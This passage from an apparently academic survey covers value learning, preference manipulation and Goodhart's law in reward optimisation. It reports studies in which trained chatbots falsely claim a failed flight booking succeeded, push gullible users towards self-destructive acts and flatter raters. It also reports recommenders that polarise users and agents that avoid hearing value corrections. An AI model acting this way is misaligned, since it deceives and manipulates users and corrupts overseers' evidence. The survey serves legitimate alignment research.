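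For behaviour over time, the method gives each value $v_i$ its own reward function $R_{v_i}$, and person $j$ has a weight $w_{ji}$ for each:

$$R_j(s,a)=\sum_i w_{ji}\,R_{v_i}(s,a)$$

This makes the result easier to inspect and correct than a single learned score. A driver can see that the system estimates they care twice as much about time as about fuel, and say that this is wrong. The approach also separates disagreements about what a value means from disagreements about how much it matters.

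Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations, one about firefighters and one based on Shanghai's road network. They assume that someone has already listed the relevant values, that everyone understands them in much the same way, and that people choose rationally given the weight they place on each value. They acknowledge that people may understand the same value differently. For example, some people think of fairness as balanced give and take, and others as an equal division of work. The assumption of rational choice would also be a problem in Nina's case, because the method would treat her spending as evidence of how little she values security.

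Adding up weighted scores also means that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another. This is reasonable for time and fuel, but it implies that some level of material security would make up for the would-be emigrant losing every political freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest keeping the scores separate, then choosing how to combine them in each situation. A system could rank one value above all others, require a minimum level of freedom before considering security, or leave some options unranked. A system that used a minimum would have to learn where each person sets it.

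## When the system can influence the values it learns

Most of the methods so far treat a person's values as fixed while the system learns about them. But a system that acts while it learns can change its own evidence, for instance by asking a leading question, and it can also change the person's values. Either way, it may learn values that are easier to satisfy than the ones its designers wanted it to find.

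### Steering the answer

Take an invented example in which a drone is carrying a sandwich to its owner, who is equally likely to be at home or at the office. Delivering to the right place is worth 10 at home but only 4 at the office, because the sandwich gets cold on the way. Delivering to the wrong place is worth 0. The drone can fly to the house without asking, or it can first send a message, which subtracts 1 from the total. The owner always answers a plain question truthfully. But the drone could instead write that it will go to the house unless it hears otherwise, and an owner at the office would be too busy to reply to that message 80% of the time.

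| Action | Judged by the drone's present values | Judged by its later values, if the answer settles the destination | Judged by its later values, if the owner's location settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly home without asking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask plainly | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Send the slanted message | 3.7 | 8.4 | 4.4 |

The drone's present values give each destination half the weight, so a trip home scores 5 and a trip to the office scores 2, whatever the owner replies. A drone that judges by these values never asks. A drone that judges by the values it will have after the reply gains by asking, but if the reply defines the right destination, it gains more by sending the slanted message. Only the rule in the last column, which treats the reply as evidence of where the owner is, leads the drone to ask plainly. Dewey's formula allows either of the last two rules, because designers must still decide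 what makes a utility function correct.

An agent may use its current values to manipulate the values it will learn, which *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) calls "motivated value selection". In the paper's example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Suppose it already knows that its programmers would answer "cake", but its values will change only if it hears them say so. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values remain evenly split, so it causes three deaths and scores $0.5\times3=1.5$. The second score is higher, so the agent avoids asking.

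A Bayesian agent cannot treat facts this way. If it knows what it will believe tomorrow, it must already believe it today. Armstrong proposed the same requirement for values, which he called conservation of expected ethics. For every action $a$, every fact $h$ and every candidate utility function $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h)$$

The agent may still learn that cake is right, but it can't expect any action to shift its beliefs towards cake. This requirement has to hold for each fact separately. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and expects to hear that the harder one is right. On average, hearing this wouldn't shift its beliefs towards either cake or death, but it would lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would avoid hearing it.

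Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this requirement, and thought it might be too strong to be useful. He also described an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from $u$ to $v$, it adopts

$$U=v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u)$$

The two constants replace what the agent expects to gain under $v$ with what it would have expected to gain had it kept $u$. The agent therefore has no reason to cause or prevent the change from $u$ to $v$. But it also has no reason to look for better values or to protect the mechanism through which people update its values, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

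### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) generalises these ideas. It treats a learning process as a rule that takes a complete history $h$ of actions and observations and gives each reward function a probability. Let $\bar R_h$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of $\bar R_h$ is the same whatever policy the system follows. In the drone example, letting the reply define the destination makes the process riggable, because the slanted message raises the chance of "home" from 50% to 90%.

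A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 to a banker and 1 to a doctor.

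| What the child knows about the parents | Learning process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The choice may change the answer, but the child cannot predict how |
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | None, since both parents reveal the same fact |

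A riggable process can make an agent give up reward under every goal it is considering. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, the child in the first row still asks her and gets 9, instead of asking the father and getting 1. But whichever career is right, asking her is worse than asking him. In a simulated version, an agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. Its reward was 4.9 by its own count but −0.1 by the parents' standard.

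Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way. But it can still reverse what it learns. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals.

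An uninfluenceable process rules out the swap, but it doesn't guarantee good values, since a process that always concludes that only money matters is also uninfluenceable. Requiring uninfluenceability also makes errors hard to correct. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This is a serious drawback because a first attempt at a human model or a list of values is likely to contain mistakes that people notice only once the system is running.

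Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the system aim at what the process would have concluded under some fixed default policy. For example, they could tell it to maximise the reward function they would have put in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The system could put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what they would have written. In the simulation with independent parents, an ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and expected 5.2. The experimenters counted the mother's answer as correct, and by that standard the agent earned 2.45. An agent that aimed at what the mother would have said earned 5.0. Outside such a simulation, the system would have to predict an event that never happens, and nobody could check the prediction directly.

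### When people really change

A drone delivering a sandwich can treat its owner's location as the correct destination only if it cannot influence where the owner goes. If it falsely reports a leak in the kitchen, the owner will rush home, which makes home the correct destination. Similarly, if a system changes what people want, its estimate of their values may be accurate only because it changed those values to match. But banning all influence would be too strict, since people often go to teachers and therapists in order to change.

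Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the reward function $R_\theta$ depend on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. Designers who want to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

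must therefore decide which $\theta$ should judge each step. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further dose at 100. An AI that goes by his preferences at each moment loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, so converting him pays off over three steps or more.

In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a problem with each.

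| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so converting Bob pays even over a single step |
| The person's at the start | Prevents legitimate changes of mind, and can make the later person miserable, like Derek |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
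| The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | Often permits only inaction |
| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still lead people away from it |
| Every set the person could come to have, each with a veto over doing worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

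Common methods already follow some of these rules, usually without anyone having chosen them. Recommender systems that maximise long-term clicks follow the first. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF close to the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition chooses one privileged set.

The last rule is the safest, and it allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. But those versions include any that the AI could produce by manipulation, so Bob the conspiracy theorist has a veto even though he may never exist. A more capable AI could produce more such versions. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same formal model, with the same numbers, can describe a change many people would approve of, such as an AI persisting until Bob, who at first hated exercise, came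 to love it. Designers therefore have to judge which influences are legitimate, and that judgement is another normative assumption.

### Simulated recommender systems

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether a recommender would learn to shift preferences. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the available content could satisfy. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over time. A third also planned ahead, but received extra reward for choosing content that would have appealed to users if they had kept their initial preferences, or if they had been shown random recommendations instead.

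| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with extra reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender did best on engagement and worst on both other measures, because it drove users towards one narrow set of preferences. The third avoided this but got less engagement. These results used the simulation's true rules for how preferences change, but the long-term recommenders ranked in the same order under a model that learned the rules from 7,500 interaction records.

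In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender that learned a more elaborate strategy. It showed five types of simulated user 30 articles in a row, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each. Seeing an article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own. The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out a user's politics, and the second quarter mostly showing articles the user disliked. In the second half, it mostly showed articles from the side that the user now favoured more strongly. It did not do this to centrists, because it could not polarise them. Training repeatedly produced this strategy, even though a much simpler recommender, which chose at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about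 as much reward.

Both teams built their simulations so that shifting preferences would increase the system's reward. Their experiments are good evidence that a system trained by reinforcement learning will learn to shift preferences under those conditions, but they don't measure how often those conditions occur on real platforms.

### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. Each round, they trained the chatbot towards highly rated conversations and away from badly rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

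In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This false report corrupts the evidence in the same way as the hidden installation failure that Lang and colleagues analysed. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation assumed that those who did would enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to encourage users to try it and to leave out the risks. Here training rewarded the chatbot for changing the person, although Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

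They also tested what happens when most users give sensible feedback. In a therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for supporting self-destructive wishes. The background notes for these users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged these users to act on their wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training.

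The remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, it led the chatbot to replace lying with the subtler tactic of talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

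The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues reply that the simulated feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority, since the chatbot learned to single out 2% of users. This is persuasive as long as conversations show who belongs to that minority. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

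In a later study, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models with 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and trained them on the versions that 20 simulated people preferred. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Some of the increases were large only in relative terms. One model's rate of disinformation in social media posts nearly tripled, but only from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so training on simulated approval carried over to human judges.

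Evidence from real conversations is less dramatic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average.

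Approval also depended on whether users noticed the harm. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They gave much lower ratings to those in which they had acted against their values, probably because many said they regretted it. Feedback can therefore correct a harm that people recognise, but it may reward one that has changed their beliefs. Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different answer, so the ratings don't prove that users preferred the risky behaviour. The researchers also used a reward model, which Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts. This neither encouraged nor discouraged the risky behaviour much.

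Ratings cannot show directly how a conversation affected someone, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments that track people's beliefs and decisions. It covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative techniques from how well they work.

Developers of a chatbot in public use have met a milder form of this problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often left clarifying questions unrated and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so a model that predicted ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learned to reward flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of the same fault. The chatbot's developers concluded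 that predicted ratings were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They now use them only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers, and limit how strongly that score can shape the chatbot.

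## Why optimising an approximation of values can fail

Suppose a system has good evidence and cannot influence the people it learns from, so its estimate of their values is nearly right. Choosing the option that scores highest on that estimate can still end badly, because the highest-scoring options tend to be ones the estimate overrates. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. "Goodhart's law" now covers any proxy that stops tracking its target when it is optimised.

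### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising an approximation can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional form needs only random error in the approximation. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), somebody drafts basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest one is rarely the best.

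Suppose each option's score $M$ is its true value $G$ plus an independent error $\varepsilon$, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}\,m=\frac{m}{2}$$

An option that scores 3 therefore has an expected true value of 1.5. The errors average zero over all options, but not over the options that score well. The table gives averages for a system that picks the highest-scoring option from increasingly large sets.

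| Options compared | Top score | Expected true value of that option | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Searching harder still helps here, although the regret grows from 0.45 to 1.42. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest form to deal with, because Bayes' rule can correct the scores. If all the errors are equally large, the correction halves every score and doesn't change the choice, but it can if the errors differ in size. An option that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 1.6, so it beats an option that scores 3 with an error variance of 1, whose expected true value is 1.5.

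In the extremal form, optimisation leads to situations where the relationship between proxy and target is different from the one in the observed data. Suppose saving $x$ pounds a month is worth $x-x^2/250$ to Nina, because the first pounds bring security but saving the last ones means giving up every meal out with friends. If she has never saved more than £20, the straight line $x$ fits the data with an error of at most 1.6. A system that optimises this line will save all £300 available, with a predicted value of 300 and a true value of −60. Bayes' rule helps less in this case, because the system's prior would have to allow for a curve.

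The causal form arises when a system changes the proxy without changing what linked it to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score long answers highly. A chatbot trained on those scores can then make its answers longer without making them more informative.

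The adversarial form involves someone with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly untrue, about British authorities in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. A shopping assistant that ranks products by their reviews gives sellers a similar reason to write fake reviews.

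### When large errors are not rare enough

In the table of top scores, true value kept rising because very large errors were as rare as very large true values. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when very large errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with incomes and stock market returns.

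Let $V$ be the true value and $X$ an independent error, and suppose the system accepts only options whose score $X+V$ is at least $t$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit, the accepted options are no better on average than options picked at random. A related theorem applies to training that penalises a policy for departing from the original one. If the error instead has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted options grows without limit.

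For example, suppose the true values are still normal with variance 1, but the probability that an error exceeds $x$ in size is $1/x^2$ for $x$ above 1. Among a million options, the best true value is about 5, while the largest positive error is usually several hundred or more. The option with the top score therefore almost certainly has a very large error and an ordinary true value. An option that scores 10 has an expected true value of about 0.3, compared with 5 under the normal errors of the earlier example. An option that scores 100 has an expected true value of about 0.03. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which a higher score among the top options indicates a lower true value.

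Light-tailed errors can still make optimisation fail if the size of the error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is exact for options with a true value below −1 or above 1, and has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 for the ordinary options in between. The score is unbiased at every true value, but an option that scores above 5 is almost 20,000 times as likely to be an ordinary option with a large positive error as one whose true value is above 5. Selecting for even higher scores then produces options with a true value of at most 1.

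Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked roughly normal in most of the tests, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. An automated search for text that the larger model overrated reached only 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary answers, though a better search might have found more. Such reward models still fail when developers optimise them hard, and Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the models' errors depend on the true value.

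Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. Researchers do this with Atari games by limiting each change in score to between −1 and 1. But a cap distorts the reward if true value is heavy-tailed, as profits are for a stock-trading system, because all losses beyond the cap would receive the same penalty, whether large or ruinous.

### Why a small average error can cause large regret

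Developers usually judge a learned reward function by its average error on data like its training data. Rare situations have little effect on that average, but optimising the learned reward may lead to exactly those situations. Suppose that in records of the study, one action in 1,000 is shredding a document and the rest are routine. The tidying robot's learned reward is correct for every routine action, and the best of them is worth 1. For shredding, the learned reward is 2 and the true reward is −10. The average error is only $12/1000=0.012$, but a robot that maximises the learned reward will shred documents whenever it can, with a regret of 11 each time.

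Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the data that consists of action $a$ in state $s$, and $d_\pi(s,a)$ the share of a policy's own behaviour that does. The average error the policy meets, with $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $r$ for the true one, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big|\hat r-r\big|\ \le\ \max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{D(s,a)}\ \cdot\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\big|\hat r-r\big|$$

The robot shreds 1,000 times as often as the people in the records, so an average error of 0.012 in the data becomes 12 when the robot acts. If the data include every action at least occasionally, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on shredding, the average would have to be below 0.0001. In a world with many rare actions, developers cannot measure errors that small, and the guarantee does not cover actions that never appear in the data.

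Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising it. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, reversing the preference in a different share of them for each model. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies for it. More accurate proxies tended to produce better policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the system picked the best of several answers and 0.61 after reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that the more accurate proxy always led to the better policy. But proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different amounts of regret.

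The best test also depended on how hard the system optimised. When the system picked among several answers, accuracy predicted the result best if the test compared middling answers with poor ones. For reinforcement learning, comparing top answers with middling ones predicted the result better, probably because training pushed the policy towards answers near the top. Wen and colleagues created the errors by reversing labels at random, so their experiment provides little evidence about errors that all raters share, such as the hidden failures in Lang and colleagues' examples.

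### Which proxies are safe to optimise

A proxy would be safe under any amount of optimisation if improving it could never make things worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when such proxies exist. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Two functions can still be unhackable if one scores two policies equally and the other scores them differently.

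Their example is a robot that cleans some of the rooms in a house and earns a fixed reward for each.

| True rewards for attic, bedroom and kitchen | Proxy rewards | Policies ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

Leaving out the kitchen does no harm in the top row, but leaving out the bedroom as well makes the proxy hackable. Ignoring differences in value between rooms is safe only if no single room is worth more than the other two together.

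Even the safe proxies in this table stop being safe if the robot can act at random. In the top row, cleaning only the attic with probability one half has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, if all random policies are available, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies.

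The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. When a policy can vary slightly in every direction, two such sums never disagree only if they increase in the same direction. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, does not help, because those can still vary in every direction.

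Skalse and colleagues found that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. The theorem fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects its conditions. Designers could therefore limit the system to a short list of policies, but they would still have to find the right proxy for that list.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these functions to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment. They also see a problem for narrow value learning, since a reward function for one task will be hackable relative to people's broader values.

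But hackability is a very strict standard, and they acknowledge that it is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition treats a difference of a millionth the same as a disaster. It also counts policies that are excellent by the true values but poor by the proxy, which an optimiser would probably never find. They remark that a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

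Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. The definition applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as a chatbot before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, the scores with normal errors would usually be acceptable, because the top-scoring option is still much better than a random one.

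### The claim that human value is fragile

The fragility thesis that Soares took from Yudkowsky is a much stronger claim. In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless it inherits human values in detail. For example, a powerful optimiser that lacked people's dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever.

If very small differences in values were always enough for disaster, a future optimised for one person's values would be nearly worthless to everyone else, because people's values differ in many details. Some people may accept that conclusion, but it shows how much the outcome depends on the size and kind of the difference.

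*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models part of the claim mathematically. In the model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and limited resources prevent the system from increasing all of them at once. The proxy covers only some of the attributes, and the system improves it as far as possible.

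Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because they are hard to measure. In the table, the starting levels and the minimum of zero are invented, and the system reduces the two omitted attributes equally.

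| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first and reaches the best possible result partway through. It then keeps trading away diversity and well-being until none is left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest level. As in Soares's argument about tiny animatronic figures, this happens because keeping an omitted attribute above its minimum uses resources that could raise the proxy.

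Their main theorem shows that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. Moving far enough in any direction must always lead to a world that is either impossible or very bad, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can produce the first condition, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less compared with what the system gives up for it.

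In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) objects that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lowest levels may not be low enough to cause a loss. In Neth's example, true utility is $x+y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and the constraint is $2^x+2^y\le20$ with $x$ and $y$ non-negative. Optimising the proxy gives $x\approx4.25$ and $y=0$. People who started with 3 of each attribute lose, since their utility falls from 6 to about 4.25, but people who started with 2 of each gain slightly.

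The condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth applies an S-shaped function to $x+y$, so utility stays between 0 and 1. The ranking of outcomes does not change and the proxy still leads to the same corner, but the theorem no longer applies. Neth also points out that a proxy that omits nothing can still be wrong. It might give the attributes the wrong weights, or it might use something different that merely correlates with what people care about.

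Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine proxies that include every attribute. In one example, an AI manages a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. If the objective gives the number of meals too much weight, the AI may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who dislike them. They prove that optimising such a proxy can lead to an outcome as bad as the worst one in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

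How bad this is depends on the weights and on which outcomes are possible. In the recommender example, doubling revenue's proper weight reduces true utility from its maximum of 20 to 18.9, and multiplying the weight by ten reduces utility to 12.8. Value does not look fragile in this example if the weights are roughly right. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result concerns a much larger error, in which some weights are zero.

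### Why any permitted error can admit a catastrophe

Cross and colleagues also prove a result that makes no assumptions about attributes. In their model, researchers train an AI until its values pass a test, and the AI then optimises the world with increasing power. The world has finitely many states, and both people and the AI give each state a value from 0 to 1. The test limits the share of states on which they disagree. Cross and colleagues call the AI's values catastrophic if, as its power grows, the expected value for people falls to that of the worst state, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation.

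In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction that two trains are approaching. People most want both trains to go straight. If one train turns, it causes a delay, and if both turn, they crash.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

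The AI is right about three of the four states and still crashes the trains. The same failure can be constructed in any finite world where people rate no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, by giving the worst state a value of 1 and leaving the other values unchanged. A catastrophic proxy therefore exists whenever the test permits a disagreement about even one state. With 20 switches there are about a million states, so the test would have to exclude an error rate of about one in a million.

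The result is less severe if people rate some states as perfect. The AI might settle on one of those, so a proxy is catastrophic only if it is wrong about every perfect state and also overrates a bad one. But Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world a catastrophic proxy always exists, however small the permitted error. They build one by adding a spike at the worst state, so thin that random testing would almost never find it.

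### From possible to likely

These theorems about tests prove that catastrophic proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues stress, they do not give the probability that training would produce one. Calculating that probability would require specifying how likely each possible error is.

Suppose the railway has a million states, the best state has a true value of 0.9, and each error replaces the AI's value for a randomly chosen state with a random number between 0 and 1. If there is only one error, it has a 10% chance of exceeding 0.9, so the AI picks the best state about 90% of the time. If the AI is wrong about 1% of states, there are 10,000 errors, and about 1,000 of them exceed 0.9. The state it rates highest is then effectively random. If most random settings of the switches cause a crash, the AI will probably cause one too, even though it is right about 99% of states. Existence theorems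 do not distinguish between these two cases, although the second is much riskier.

Errors in trained systems are not random like this. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, and a thin spike at the worst possible state is not simple. Cross and colleagues suggest weighting proxies by their simplicity, but the weights depend on the choice of programming language, as does Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simple explanations of behaviour. A useful estimate would need evidence about which functions a particular training process tends to learn.

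Simplicity protects less against wrong weights and missing attributes. A proxy that overvalues revenue is as simple as one that values it correctly, and one that ignores well-being is simpler. These errors seem much more likely than spikes, and the recommender example suggests that their harm ranges from slight to severe.

The probability of catastrophe also depends on how far the system can optimise. The theorems describe what happens as optimisation power grows without limit, whereas a real system may never reach the states where its proxy fails. Skalse and colleagues mention the argument that AI systems will seek power, which could make even slight errors in a reward function catastrophic, but note that nobody has established this rigorously. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) raises the prior question of which models of the world would be informative about whether optimising a flawed proxy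 could lead to extinction. Earlier work on Goodhart's law had not addressed this question directly. A model with four attributes or two switches can show how a disaster might happen, but it leaves out most of what would determine how likely the disaster is.

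## How far learned objectives fail in practice, and ways to limit the damage

Theory can show that optimising a learned objective may fail, but researchers need experiments to find out how soon. These are expensive to run with people, who would have to rate thousands of outputs at every stage of training. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports their results.

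### The first measurements

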